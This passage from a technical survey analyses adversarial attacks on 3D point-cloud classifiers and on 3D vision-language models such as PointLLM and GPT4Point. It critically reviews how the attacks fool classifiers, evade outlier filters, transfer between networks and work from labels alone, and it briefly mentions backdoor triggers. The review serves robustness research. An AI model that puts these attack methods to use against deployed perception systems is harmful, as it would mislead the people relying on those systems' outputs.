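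The theory behind the test has a gap. Tang and colleagues define points as cooperative if the loss for a blend of their movements is greater than the weighted average of the losses for the separate movements, but a function that curves upwards has the opposite property. Reversing the inequality repairs this part, because the attacker is trying to make this loss small. The condition still doesn't isolate cooperation. If points have no influence on each other, $B = 0$, and a candidate passes whenever its own block $C$ curves upwards.

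So the claim that the points cooperate has to rest on the experiments. These clearly show that small groups are enough, since SCP fooled PointNet 87.8% of the time with only two points and 98.0% with five. They don't show how much the Hessian test contributes. The obvious check would be to run the same search on the 34 points with the largest gradients, but the paper's comparisons vary only the size of the group and the way of computing the Hessian. Some of SCP's advantage over the attack by Kim and colleagues may come from its longer search.

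When an attack moves fewer points, each one also has to move further. SCP's average $\ell_2$ distance was 0.449 with two points and 0.521 with 34, or about 0.32 and 0.09 per point if the points in each case move equally far. Outlier removal could catch two points that are far from where they belong. Tang and colleagues say that SCP moves two orders of magnitude fewer points than attacks on the whole cloud, but by their own figures the factor is about 30 for PointNet and 17 for DGCNN. SCP's $\ell_2$ distance on PointNet was lower than those of the five whole-cloud attacks they tested, the best of which needed 0.779, but they left out the original attack by Xiang and colleagues, which achieved targeted misclassification at 0.30.

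The earlier 62% for DGCNN was partly a limit of the attack, since SCP can fool the network every time. DGCNN is still harder to fool than PointNet, and SCP needed almost twice as many points and an $\ell_2$ distance of 1.378 to do it.

### Attacks on models that describe objects in words

All of these attacks target classifiers with a fixed list of classes. PointLLM and GPT4Point instead answer questions about a point cloud in free text. An encoder turns the cloud into feature vectors, and a projector converts these into input for a language model, which writes the answer. Liu and Cheung (January 2026) describe their paper, *On the Adversarial Robustness of 3D Large Vision-Language Models*, as the first systematic study of attacks on such models. Both models use the Point-BERT encoder, and in the versions they tested, the language model has 7 billion parameters in PointLLM and 2.7 billion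 in GPT4Point.

They compute gradients at two places. The vision attack stops at the features $f(x)$ that go into the language model. For an untargeted attack, it changes the cloud so as to minimise the cosine similarity

$$\frac{f(x) \cdot f(x+\delta)}{\lVert f(x) \rVert\, \lVert f(x+\delta) \rVert}$$

which is 1 when the old and new features point in the same direction. A targeted version moves the features towards those of another object. The caption attack goes through the entire model to the text. With $c$ for the correct description, $c^{(l)}$ for its $l$-th token (a word or piece of a word) and $q$ for the question, it minimises

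$$\sum_l \log p\big(c^{(l)} \mid c^{(<l)}, x+\delta, q\big)$$

and so makes each token of the correct answer less likely. For a targeted attack it makes the tokens of a chosen description more likely instead. Both attacks add a penalty for visible deformation and spread each displacement over neighbouring points, so that the surface stays smooth.

Success is harder to define when the answer is free text. When the model has to name the object, Liu and Cheung count an untargeted attack as successful if the model names any wrong category, and a targeted attack as successful only if it names the chosen one. Objects that the model already got wrong can count as untargeted successes, so the untargeted success rate is only meaningful next to the error rate on unaltered clouds. For longer descriptions, they have GPT-4 score each caption from 0 to 100 by how many attributes of a reference description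 it gets right or partly right. An untargeted attack should lower the score against the true description, and a targeted attack should raise the score against the chosen one.

| | Score against the true description | Score against the target description |
|---|---|---|
| PointLLM, no attack | 46.6 | 4.0 |
| PointLLM, vision attack | 26.4 | 7.1 |
| PointLLM, caption attack | 31.8 | 9.6 |
| GPT4Point, no attack | 48.4 | 4.2 |
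| GPT4Point, vision attack | 9.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT4Point, caption attack | 11.2 | 27.7 |

GPT4Point and PointLLM each capture less than half of the reference attributes on an unaltered cloud, so the attacks had less performance to degrade than in a classifier with 89% accuracy. The untargeted attacks still cut GPT4Point's score by about 80% and PointLLM's by about 40%. The targeted attacks mostly failed. The best one on PointLLM raised the score only from 4.0 to 9.6, even though it deformed the cloud badly, with a Hausdorff distance of 0.36. The targets were descriptions of objects picked at random from a different category, so these scores don't measure how easily an attacker could make the models write something harmful.

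Liu and Cheung conclude that 3D models resist targeted attacks better than image models, and attribute this to a more irregular feature space. They tested no image models, so the comparison relies on earlier work by others. Their explanation may be right, but too weak a search would give the same low scores. DGCNN also looked fairly resistant to sparse attacks until a better sparse attack was developed.

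## Keeping the altered points on the object's surface

Most of the attacks in the previous section limit how far the points move, but a small movement can still be easy to see. *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2019) attributes this to how people perceive shapes. In a photograph, the original pattern hides faint noise. A point cloud has no texture or shading, so people judge the shape mostly from depth and outline, and a few points floating off the surface make the outline look spiky.

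Software can find such points too, because they are unusually far from their neighbours. Wen and colleagues ran four targeted attacks on PointNet and then applied statistical outlier removal, a filter that deletes the most isolated points. Without the filter, every attack succeeded every time. With it, the success rates were:

| Attack | 1% of points removed | 5% removed | 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
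| Xiang and colleagues | 1.42% | 0.98% | 0.49% |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.63% | 0.36% | 0.04% |
| Tsai and colleagues | 23.84% | 14.50% | 8.12% |
| GeoA3 (Wen and colleagues) | 83.47% | 52.61% | 11.71% |

Deleting 1% of the points, about ten of 1,024, undid nearly every example from the first two attacks. The attack by Xiang and colleagues only just reaches its target class, so perhaps any disturbance would have undone it. Wen and colleagues tested this by giving the attack a loss that keeps rewarding higher confidence in the target. Its success rate after the deletion rose only to 3.21%, so the narrow margin wasn't the main problem.

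Tsai and colleagues had already tried to prevent stray points by penalising points that lie far from their neighbours. If $d_i$ is the average squared distance from point $i$ to its nearest neighbours, the penalty is the sum of $d_i$ over the points where $d_i$ exceeds a threshold. This helped against the filter, but Wen and colleagues found that it left the surfaces rugged. Liu and colleagues projected the altered points back onto the original surface, but this made the attack much less successful.

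The later methods use the tangent plane at a point, which is the flat plane that touches the surface there, and the normal, which is the direction perpendicular to that plane. An attacker who has only the points can estimate both from a point's nearest neighbours. The estimated normal is the direction in which the neighbours' positions vary least (the eigenvector of their covariance matrix with the smallest eigenvalue).

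On a sphere of radius 1, moving a point 0.05 along the normal leaves it 0.05 off the surface, while moving it 0.05 along the tangent plane leaves it only $\sqrt{1 + 0.05^2} - 1 \approx 0.001$ off. Both moves cover the same $\ell_2$ distance.

### Penalising changes in curvature

GeoA3, the attack by Wen and colleagues, lets points move in any direction but adds a penalty for changing the local shape. Let $u_i$ be the unit normal at point $x_i$ and $N_i$ its $k = 16$ nearest neighbours. The attack approximates curvature by

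$$\kappa(x_i) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{q \in N_i} \left| \frac{q - x_i}{\lVert q - x_i \rVert} \cdot u_i \right|$$

On a flat patch, every neighbour lies at a right angle to the normal, so $\kappa$ is zero. It grows as the surface bends or as the point rises above its neighbours. The curvature term $D_\kappa$ compares each altered point with the nearest original point and averages the squared differences in $\kappa$. The full objective is

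$$-\log p_t(x') + \beta\,\big(D_C + 0.1\,D_H + D_\kappa\big)$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the network gives to the target class. The attack finds $\beta$ by binary search, as Xiang and colleagues did for $\lambda$.

The terms penalize a single stray point by different amounts. If a point rises 0.05 above a flat patch where its neighbours were all 0.05 away, its $\kappa$ goes from 0 to 0.71. In a cloud of 1,024 points, the point adds about 0.0005 to the curvature term. It adds 0.00025 through the weighted Hausdorff term if no other point is further out, but only 0.000005 to the Chamfer term, which here counts both directions.

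When a filter removed 1% of the points, Wen and colleagues' attack succeeded 83.47% of the time. Success fell to 24.51% without the Hausdorff term, 53.85% without the curvature term, and only 82.17% without the Chamfer term. When the filter removed 20% of the points, the curvature term mattered most, probably because it spreads the change over more of the surface.

In their main comparison, Wen and colleagues report geometric regularity rather than distances. For each point, this measure averages the neighbours' distances from the local tangent plane, and the largest average in the cloud is the score. A lower score means a smoother surface. GeoA3 scored 0.0968 and the attack by Xiang and colleagues scored 0.1772. The ordering was similar on PointNet++ and DGCNN.

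An attack on a point cloud can work without changing the object's shape, by spacing the points differently over the same surface. Rescanning the object would sample new points and undo the attack, so Wen and colleagues built a second version of GeoA3 meant to alter the surface itself. It penalizes uneven spacing, and after each step it keeps only the part of each point's displacement that lies along the surface normal, which lets the surface bulge or sink but stops the points from sliding along it.

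To test this version, they reconstructed a surface from each altered cloud and sampled new points from it. The attack succeeded on 19.65% of objects against PointNet, 11.20% against PointNet++ and 8.24% against DGCNN. They then 3D-printed and scanned 15 of the objects on which the attack had succeeded, and 11 (73%) still fooled PointNet. Because these 15 were chosen from the successes, the rate over all objects would be lower, about 14% if the 15 were typical.

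### Sliding points along the surface

Huang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Shape-invariant 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, do the reverse and remove the part of the movement that lies along the normal. They rotate the coordinates at each point so that the third axis is the normal, hold the third coordinate fixed, and rotate back after the step. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss at point $i$, this amounts to using

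$$t_i = g_i - (g_i \cdot u_i)\,u_i, \qquad s_i = \lVert t_i \rVert$$

The direction $t_i$ is the steepest within the tangent plane, and the sensitivity $s_i$ is the fastest rate at which sliding the point in that plane can change the loss. A point with gradient (3, 4, 12) and a normal along the third axis has a sensitivity of 5, although its full gradient has length 13. The white-box attack takes 50 steps of size 0.007, recalculates the tangent planes as it goes, and limits the change in each coordinate to 0.16.

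On ModelNet40, this untargeted attack fooled PointNet 99.8% of the time, DGCNN 99.9%, and CurveNet, a newer classifier, 100%. On PointNet, the Chamfer distance was 0.000215 and the Hausdorff distance 0.0204, compared with 0.000325 and 0.0211 for the attack by Xiang and colleagues. The constraint lowered success more on ShapeNet Part, a dataset of 16 object categories, where the attack fooled the three networks 90.9% to 95.2% of the time.

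The shape-invariant attack made its biggest gain against outlier removal. With the filter in front of PointNet, it still succeeded 97.4% of the time, compared with 69.6% for GeoA3 and 12.0% for the attack by Xiang and colleagues. Against a PointNet trained on adversarial examples, however, it succeeded 90.0% of the time, less often than GeoA3 (99.6%) or Xiang and colleagues' attack (94.8%). Keeping points on the surface defeats a filter that removes points off the surface, but it also rules out changes that other defences may not stop.

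Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method works poorly where the surface curves sharply. Near an edge with a radius of 0.05, sliding a point by 0.05 takes it about 0.02 off the surface, about 17 times as far as on the sphere of radius 1. The estimated normals are also least accurate near such edges. Huang and colleagues suggest smaller steps, which take more time. Sliding points along a flat surface doesn't change the object's shape, so it gives a physical attacker no change to print.

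The query version needs only the victim's class probabilities. The attacker computes the sensitivity map on a different network, usually DGCNN, and sorts the points by sensitivity. For each point in turn, the attack tries moving it a fixed distance along its steepest tangent direction and in the opposite direction, and keeps a move only if it lowers the victim's probability for the correct class.

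This works because different networks tend to be sensitive to the same points. Huang and colleagues compared the top 30% of points on pairs of networks and found an overlap of 75.8%, where random choice would give 30%. The attack needed fewer queries than SimBA, an image attack that they adapted and that picks coordinates at random:

| Victim model | Success rate | Average queries | Average queries, SimBA |
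|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet++ | 95.8% | 417.0 | 683.8 |
| PAConv | 100% | 53.9 | 73.2 |
| CurveNet | 99.9% | 81.5 | 114.5 |

With the points ranked by Zheng and colleagues' deletion saliency instead, the attack took 987.9 queries on PointNet++ and succeeded slightly less often, perhaps because deleting a point can have a large effect even when sliding it has little.

But the query version preserves shape less well than the name "shape-invariant" suggests. Each move in these tests was 0.32 long, on objects scaled to fit a unit cube. On a ball of radius 0.5, a tangent move of that length ends 0.09 outside the surface. The query version's Hausdorff distance on PointNet was 0.0431, about twice that of the white-box attack. Outlier removal also reduced its success more, at least on some networks. Success fell to 49.2% on PAConv, with an average of 1,188 queries, but only to 89.7% on PointNet.

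### Pulling points back to the surface

The tangent plane is only a local approximation of the surface. Tang, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds Guided by Point-to-Surface Field*, train a network to predict the direction back to the surface from any nearby position. They treat the surface as a region of high probability density, where points are likely to lie. The network is a denoiser trained on noisy clouds to predict the gradient of the log density, $F(q) = \nabla_q \log Q(q)$, which points towards the surface.

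Each round of the attack starts with the ordinary gradient direction $d_i$ for each point and changes it to

$$d_i + 0.5\,\lVert x'_i - x_i \rVert\, \frac{F(x'_i)}{\lVert F(x'_i) \rVert}$$

The attack then moves the point in that direction, and moves it farther if it is already far from its starting position.

The attack succeeded every time on PointNet, DGCNN and PointConv. On ModelNet40, its Chamfer distances for the three models, in that order, were 0.000111, 0.000190 and 0.000180, its Hausdorff distances 0.0036, 0.0032 and 0.0025, and its $\ell_2$ distances 0.366, 0.619 and 0.528. Tang, Du and colleagues didn't test it against outlier removal.

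Removing the field roughly doubled the Chamfer distance on PointNet, to 0.000227, and reversing the field increased it slightly more. This effect is surprisingly large given the formula. An $\ell_2$ distance of 0.366 over 1,024 points is about 0.011 per point, so the pull has a length of about 0.006, while the paper defines the direction $d_i$ as having length 1. The pull therefore turns the step by at most a third of a degree. It may add up over many rounds, or the code may scale the two parts differently from the formula.

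### Changing loops and cavities

*Topo-ADV* (Nampoothiry, Venkatapuram and colleagues, April 2026) is based on the idea that classifiers depend on a point cloud's topology, meaning its separate pieces, loops and enclosed cavities. The attack is designed to change this topology while penalising changes in local geometry.

Whether a set of points contains a loop depends on which points are connected. Persistent homology grows a ball around every point and records the radius at which each feature appears and disappears, so there is no need to choose a single scale. For 12 points evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, neighbouring balls touch and form a loop when their radius reaches 0.26. At a radius of 1 the balls fill the middle and the loop disappears, so its lifetime is 0.74. Features with long lifetimes usually reflect the shape, while those with short lifetimes are mostly noise.

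Topo-ADV turns the list of appearances and lifetimes into a vector $\phi$ through a small network, so that gradients can flow back to the points. Its topology loss has one term for the change in $\phi$ and another for the lifetimes of up to 50 of the longest-lived features of each kind. The attack first shortens these lifetimes and then lengthens them. The total loss is

$$10\,L_{\mathrm{cls}} + 0.001\,L_{\mathrm{top}} + 5\,L_{\mathrm{geom}}$$

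where $L_{\mathrm{cls}}$ is the misclassification loss and $L_{\mathrm{geom}}$ penalises the Chamfer distance, changes in normals and curvature, and uneven movement of neighbouring points. After each step, the attack removes the normal component of the displacement, as the shape-invariant attack does.

The attack by Nampoothiry and colleagues fooled PointNet on 99.86% of ModelNet40 objects and DGCNN on all of them, and it succeeded every time against both networks on ShapeNet Part and ScanObjectNN. They report no test with outlier removal. On ModelNet40 they report a Chamfer distance of 0.0024, an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.54 and a Hausdorff distance of 0.23. If the objects fit the usual sphere of radius 1, at least one point is about a quarter of the radius from the nearest point in the other cloud, which is hard to reconcile with their description of the clouds as geometrically indistinguishable.

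There is little evidence that changing the topology fools the classifiers. The attack succeeded 99.19% of the time on PointNet with the misclassification loss alone, and 99.09% with the topology loss added. The formula also contradicts the stated aim, because minimising the term $+\lVert \phi(x') - \phi(x) \rVert^2$ favours keeping the topology the same. The plus sign may be a misprint. Nampoothiry and colleagues measure a change in the cavities of the attacked clouds, but moving points for any reason can change these measurements, and they don't compare the change with that from an attack without a topology loss.

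### Who checked that people can't see the change

Of these four papers, only the one on GeoA3 includes a test with human observers. Wen and colleagues showed 128 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk pictures of an original cloud and two altered versions, one from GeoA3 and one from the attack by Xiang and colleagues, and asked which version looked more like the original. They chose the GeoA3 version in 82.06% of 1,500 trials. This is good evidence that GeoA3's changes are less noticeable than those of the other attack, which is known for stray points. It doesn't show that the changes are imperceptible, since people had to choose one version even if both looked obviously wrong.

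A better test would have people sort a mix of altered and unaltered clouds. Work on backdoor attacks, which plant a hidden trigger in the training data, has come closer to this. In *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud* (2022), 20 people saw a random mixture of clean and altered samples. *Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness* (2025) followed a similar protocol with 20 people who had studied computer science. They saw an unaltered reference and rated from 1 to 5 how likely each of the other samples was to have been modified. Both groups are small, and people who know what to look for may notice more than others.

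The other three papers rely on pictures and geometric measures, which often give conflicting results. Tang, Du and colleagues ran several untargeted attacks on PointNet with ModelNet40, each set to reach 100% success. Earth mover's distance, in the last column, pairs the points of the two clouds one to one so that the total movement is as small as possible.

| Attack | Chamfer ($10^{-4}$) | Hausdorff ($10^{-2}$) | $\ell_2$ | Curvature change ($10^{-2}$) | Earth mover's ($10^{-2}$) |
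|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient steps | 4.039 | 5.565 | 0.789 | 0.775 | 0.864 |
| Xiang and colleagues | 6.115 | 4.372 | 0.863 | 1.215 | 1.410 |
| GeoA3 | 4.646 | 0.497 | 1.307 | 0.396 | 2.319 |
| Shape-invariant | 2.768 | 2.595 | 0.731 | 0.271 | 0.725 |
| Point-to-surface field | 1.110 | 0.358 | 0.366 | 0.260 | 0.449 |

GeoA3 is 11 times better than plain gradient steps by Hausdorff distance, but worse by $\ell_2$, Chamfer and earth mover's distance. It moves many points a little, and its loss keeps rewarding higher confidence after the attack has succeeded. The shape-invariant attack beats GeoA3 on every measure here except Hausdorff distance, where it is five times worse.

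The point-to-surface field has the best result in every column of this table, but on ShapeNet Part with DGCNN it changed curvature more than GeoA3 did (0.0252 compared with 0.0170). The baseline may also be weak, since the attack by Xiang and colleagues needs an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.863 here but needed only 0.30 in their own targeted tests. That is less than the point-to-surface field's 0.366, although the test objects and trained networks differ.

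*Imperceptible Transfer Attack and Defense on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2021), which introduced an attack that moves points along their normals, shows pictures of GeoA3's results and comments that people would easily notice the uneven spacing. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eidos* that optimising a single measure often produces changes that people can see. Their attack therefore reduces several measures in turn, after removing from each step the part that would affect the misclassification. They found that improving some of the measures makes others worse.

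In *Hide in Thicket*, Lou, Jia and colleagues (2024) question whether the shape needs to stay the same at all. Their attack, HiT-ADV, smoothly deforms regions where the curvature already varies a lot. Their intuition is that people know what a flat tabletop should look like but not the exact folds of a complicated part.

HiT-ADV and Topo-ADV rank in opposite orders on the two measures that Nampoothiry and colleagues use. One compares how much the curvature varies from place to place before and after the attack, and the other measures how evenly the points are spaced. On DGCNN with ModelNet40, HiT-ADV has the best curvature score of 11 attacks, 0.19, and Topo-ADV has the second worst, 2.85. Topo-ADV does better on spacing, with a score of 0.014 against 0.287 for HiT-ADV. HiT-ADV uses nearly the same curvature quantity to choose where to deform the object, which may give it an advantage on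 the first measure. The spacing scores of the other ten attacks all lie between 0.28 and 0.56, so Topo-ADV's may have been calculated differently. Nampoothiry and colleagues argue that even spacing matters more because people are sensitive to irregular density, but they didn't test this with observers.

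## Attacking a classifier without seeing inside it

Xiang and colleagues attacked PointNet by shifting points, and every time they made it give the particular wrong answer they had chosen. When they gave the same altered clouds to other networks, PointNet++ misclassified only 3.9% of them and DGCNN 1.9%, even though any wrong answer now counted as a success. Xiang and colleagues note that image attacks transfer better between networks.

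The usual explanation is that the three networks group and pool points differently, so an attack that follows the gradient of one network, the source model, exploits details that the others don't share.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the shifted points fooled a second PointNet just 5.5% of the time, even though it had the same design and differed only in its random starting weights. So the attack is specific to the network's weights as well as its design. The design matters more when the change is large. Three added clusters of points fooled the second PointNet in 48.3% of cases, but DGCNN in only 16.9% and PointNet++ in 8.9%.

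Even the low transfer rates may consist mostly of mistakes the networks would make without an attack. In *AdvPC*, Hamdi, Rojas and colleagues (2019) repeated the point-shifting attack on PointNet. One version of PointNet++ misclassified 8.4% of the altered objects, and DGCNN misclassified 6.8%. They reported that these networks get 8.5% and 6.3% of unaltered objects wrong, so the attack seems to have added almost nothing. In *Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2025) counted only objects that the victim had classified correctly before the attack. They found that the same attack transferred from PointNet to DGCNN about 1.3% of the time on ShapeNet Part and 1.4% on ModelNet10, a smaller dataset related to ModelNet40.

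### Attacks that survive a change to the cloud

AdvPC, the attack by Hamdi and colleagues, makes use of an autoencoder, a network that compresses a cloud into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary objects tends to rebuild an ordinary object, and so it removes most adversarial changes. AdvPC looks for changes that get through. If $F$ is the source model, $G$ the autoencoder and $f$ a loss that falls as the network moves towards a wrong answer, the attack minimises

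$$(1-\gamma)\, f\big(F(x')\big) + \gamma\, f\big(F(G(x'))\big)$$

within a fixed budget. The first term asks the altered cloud to fool the source model directly, and the second asks the rebuilt cloud to fool it too. The weight $\gamma$ is 0.25. A change that survives rebuilding probably resembles a real difference between objects, and other networks trained on the same objects should react to it. In one example, an altered toilet came out of the autoencoder looking like a chair.

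With DGCNN as the source model, AdvPC raised transfer to PointNet++ from 11.2% to 46.0%, and to PointNet from 9.2% to 19.6%, but lowered the success rate on DGCNN itself from 100% to 94.8%. Its perturbations are also partly specific to the autoencoder used to compute them. When Hamdi and colleagues put a newly trained autoencoder in front of DGCNN, the attack succeeded only 17.2% of the time.

ITA, the attack from *Imperceptible Transfer Attack and Defense on 3D Point Cloud Classification*, moves each point along its surface normal by at most 0.02. To improve transfer, it trains a small network $T$ that distorts the whole cloud, mostly by shifting, rotating and shearing it. In each of ten rounds, ITA first adjusts the points so that the source model is wrong both with and without the distortion. It then trains $T$ to find a new distortion that makes the source model classify the altered cloud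 correctly again, while still recognising the original object. After the last round, ITA computes the final change against the source model with $T$ applied to its input.

The learned distortion does nearly all the work. With PointNet as the source model, these are the success rates on DGCNN:

| Attack | Without the distortion | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient attack | 0.63% | 34.52% |
| Xiang and colleagues | 1.28% | 35.75% |
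| GeoA3 | 2.59% | 40.83% |
| ITA | 4.43% | 42.19% |

Moving points along the normal helps a little, but any of the four attacks becomes far more transferable if it has to keep working after a well-chosen distortion. Random distortions help less. ITA reached 20.04% with random shifts, rotations, shears and noise applied to the whole cloud, and 26.76% with separate random changes to each point. The training takes a lot of computation because each of the ten rounds includes 500 attack steps.

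### Attacks on what the networks have in common

MAT-Adv, by Tang, Gao and colleagues, changes the object's medial axis, a skeleton made of the centres of the largest spheres that fit inside the shape. A table leg becomes a row of small spheres along its middle. An encoder turns the point cloud into 128 spheres, each with a centre, a radius and some extra features, and a decoder places eight points on each sphere to rebuild a cloud of 1,024 points. The attack adjusts the spheres, so neighbouring points move together. In each step it switches off the changes to a random half of the spheres, which stops it from relying on a few of them.

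Since MAT-Adv replaces every point, rebuilding an object might by itself cause misclassifications. Tang, Gao and colleagues checked this by rebuilding unaltered objects, and the accuracy of four networks fell by no more than 1.2 percentage points. MAT-Adv's success therefore comes almost entirely from its adversarial changes.

Critical feature guidance (CFG) uses the source model's internal features. In *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance*, Pang, Chen and colleagues (2025) observed that different networks rely on mostly the same parts of an object, such as the nose, wings and tail of an airplane. Their evidence is a set of pictures with the 200 most important points marked. The overlap Huang and colleagues measured between the sensitive points of different networks is firmer evidence.

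CFG takes the features $A_k(x')$ from a middle layer of the source model and multiplies each by its gradient $G$, which measures how much the feature influences the decision. It minimises the sum of these products along with the usual misclassification loss and a penalty on Chamfer distance. Suppose two features have gradients of 3 and 0.1. Lowering the first feature by 1 reduces the sum by 3, while lowering the second by 1 reduces it by only 0.1. The attack therefore concentrates on the features that matter most to the correct answer.

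With PointNet as the source model, the extra term raised transfer to DGCNN from 2.4% to 39.3%, and transfer to a version of PointNet++ from 15.8% to 80.6%. In tests with DGCNN as the source, choosing the second of its four convolutional layers worked best. Pang and colleagues suggest that the first layer hasn't yet picked out the important features, while the later ones are too specific to the source model.

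The newest of these attacks is CoSA, which Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective*, published in January. It describes each object as a blend of five typical examples of its class. An autoencoder first turns the cloud into a vector of 384 numbers. CoSA then finds weights $\alpha$ for the five examples, whose vectors form the columns of a matrix $D$, so that $D\alpha$ is close to the object's own vector. The attack changes the examples and decodes

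$$z' = (D + U\Gamma)\,\alpha$$

back into a cloud. $U$ contains three directions in the 384-dimensional space, and $\Gamma$ sets how far each example moves along them. The idea is that a few shared directions leave little room for changes that exploit one network's quirks.

As the objective is written, however, the three directions don't restrict the attack. CoSA optimises $U$ for each cloud, so $U\Gamma\alpha$ can be any vector, and a single freely chosen direction would be enough for that. The experiments fit this reading. The attack transferred from PointNet to DGCNN 27.4% of the time without either idea, 32.2% with the three directions alone, 52.3% with the typical examples alone, and 55.1% with both.

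So the gain comes mainly from replacing the object with a blend of five examples. That step may lose detail and cause errors even without an adversarial change. Tang, Liu and colleagues measure how well the autoencoder rebuilds objects, but they don't report how often the victim classifiers mislabel an unperturbed blend, so it's hard to tell how much of CoSA's success is due to the adversarial change.

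### How often the attacks transfer

Tang, Liu and colleagues compare most of these methods on ModelNet40. The table gives their success rates with DGCNN as the source model and a budget of 0.18. PCT is a transformer, and PointMamba is a state-space model, which reads the points as a sequence while updating a running summary. AOF, an attack from 2022, mainly changes the broad, slowly varying part of the shape.

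| Attack | PointNet | PCT | PointMamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | 3.6% | 5.7% | 7.5% |
| AdvPC | 19.6% | 18.2% | 48.8% |
| AOF | 20.7% | 29.7% | 63.3% |
| MAT-Adv | 27.8% | 21.8% | 53.9% |
| CFG | 29.3% | 36.5% | 70.9% |
| CoSA | 39.7% | 45.7% | 73.4% |

All six attacks fool DGCNN itself at least 94% of the time. Transfer has improved much since the first attack, but the best method still fails against PointNet and the transformer more than half the time.

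PointMamba is much easier to fool than the other two. Its ordinary error rate can't explain this, since the attack by Xiang and colleagues produced only 7.5% errors on it. Mamba3D, another network of this type, was also easier to fool in tests by Tang, Gao and colleagues on ShapeNet Part. MAT-Adv, again computed on DGCNN, fooled it 60.1% of the time, compared with 21.8% for PCT and 16.4% for Point Transformer. Some attacks computed on PointMamba transfer poorly to other networks. CFG, for example, fooled PointNet in only 10.4% of cases.

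Some figures in the table were probably copied from earlier experiments with different trained networks. Several figures for older attacks, including AdvPC's 19.6% and CFG's 29.3% on PointNet, match those in earlier papers to the decimal place, and new runs on newly trained networks would be unlikely to reproduce them all. The ranking of attacks that are only a few points apart may therefore not mean much.

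Transfer rates are much higher on ScanObjectNN, the dataset of real scans, than on ModelNet40. For attacks transferred from DGCNN to PCT, CoSA's success rate rose from 45.7% on ModelNet40 to 77.7% on ScanObjectNN, and the rate for the attack by Xiang and colleagues rose from 5.7% to 29.8%. Pang and colleagues attribute such increases to the classifiers, which do worse on real scans even without an attack, and Tang, Gao and colleagues give a similar explanation. A transfer rate on ScanObjectNN is therefore not very informative unless it excludes objects that the victim misclassified before the attack.

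The attacker in these experiments also knows more than "black-box" might suggest. The source and victim models are trained on the same dataset with the same classes, and the autoencoders in AdvPC and CoSA are trained on similar data. An attacker who had to guess the victim's classes or collect different training objects would probably do worse.

### How visible a budget of 0.18 is

AdvPC, MAT-Adv, CFG and CoSA all use budgets that limit the change in each coordinate to 0.18 and 0.45. On an object scaled to a sphere of radius 1, a point moved by the full budget on all three axes travels 0.31 or 0.78. For a car 4.5 metres long, the budgets are about 40 centimetres and 1 metre along each axis. Even the smaller budget can move a point past its neighbours, and it is more than twice the largest that Sun and colleagues tested.

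Hamdi and colleagues chose the limit of 0.18 because attacks on DGCNN reach their maximum success there, and they picked 0.45 arbitrarily from the range above it. Neither limit was meant to mark what people can see. Later papers kept both values so that their results could be compared.

A budget is only an upper limit, and most points move less. Tang, Liu and colleagues list an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.068 for CoSA, 0.093 for CFG and 0.0027 for the attack by Xiang and colleagues. These are presumably average movements per point, because the last figure is smaller than the Hausdorff distance they give for the same attack, which would be impossible for a total over all points. If so, CoSA moves the average point 25 times as far as the attack by Xiang and colleagues, or about 15 centimetres on the car. Much of the improvement in transfer may come from larger changes, which would fit the earlier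 finding that added clusters transfer better than slightly shifted points.

ITA is the exception, transferring from PointNet to DGCNN 42.2% of the time although it moved no point by more than 0.02, which is less than 5 centimetres on the car. CFG reached 39.3% on the same pair of networks with its budget of 0.18, and CoSA reached 55.1%. These rates aren't directly comparable because the trained networks and test objects differ, but ITA's budget is so much smaller that it is an obvious baseline. The papers on MAT-Adv, CFG and CoSA all omit it from their comparisons.

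### Querying the victim model

An attacker who can query the victim classifier and see its outputs doesn't have to rely on transfer alone. If the classifier returns a probability for each class, the attacker can use the query version of the shape-invariant attack, which needed 54 to 417 queries on average, depending on the network. But the classifier's operator is more likely to notice many nearly identical queries than a single transferred point cloud.

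Many systems return only a label, and small changes to a cloud usually don't change that label because they don't cross the boundary between two classes. Label-only attacks therefore start from a cloud that the classifier already puts in another class and move it towards the original object, stopping just before the label becomes correct. If the attacker can blend the two objects in any proportion, each query halves the range of proportions in which the boundary could lie, so ten queries narrow that range to about a thousandth of its original size.

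Blending is easy for images but not for point clouds, because the points have no fixed order. For example, if two copies of the same circle are ordered so that each point is paired with the one opposite it, averaging the pairs collapses the circle to a single dot at its centre.

*3DHacker* (2023), by Tao, Liu and colleagues, avoids this problem by blending the clouds' frequencies instead of their coordinates. The method links each point to its neighbours and breaks the shape down into patterns over this network. Slowly varying patterns describe the overall shape, and quickly varying ones describe fine detail. The patterns can be sorted from slow to fast whatever order the points are in, so the attacker can match them between two clouds. Once a blended cloud lies on the boundary, the attack moves it along the boundary towards the original, changing both its coordinates and its frequencies.

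*Hard-Label Black-Box Attacks on 3D Point Clouds* (2024) extends the same approach. Its attack learns how to mix the frequencies instead of using a fixed rule, and adjusts coordinates and frequencies together during the walk.

The walk is where most of the queries go. In the standard image version, the attacker adds $B$ small random changes $u_b$ to the cloud on the boundary and asks for the label each time. The estimated direction is

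$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi_b\, u_b$$

where $\phi_b$ is 1 if the victim's answer is still wrong and −1 if it has become correct. If the boundary is roughly flat nearby and the cloud has $d$ coordinates, the cosine between this estimate and the true direction is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{\pi}{2}\, d/B}}$$

A cloud of 1,024 points has 3,072 coordinates, so a gradient estimate from 100 queries has a cosine of only 0.14 with the true gradient. Reaching 0.5 takes about 1,600 queries, and the attacker has to repeat the estimate at every step. One 1,600-query estimate uses about four times as many queries as the whole score-based attack needed on its hardest network.

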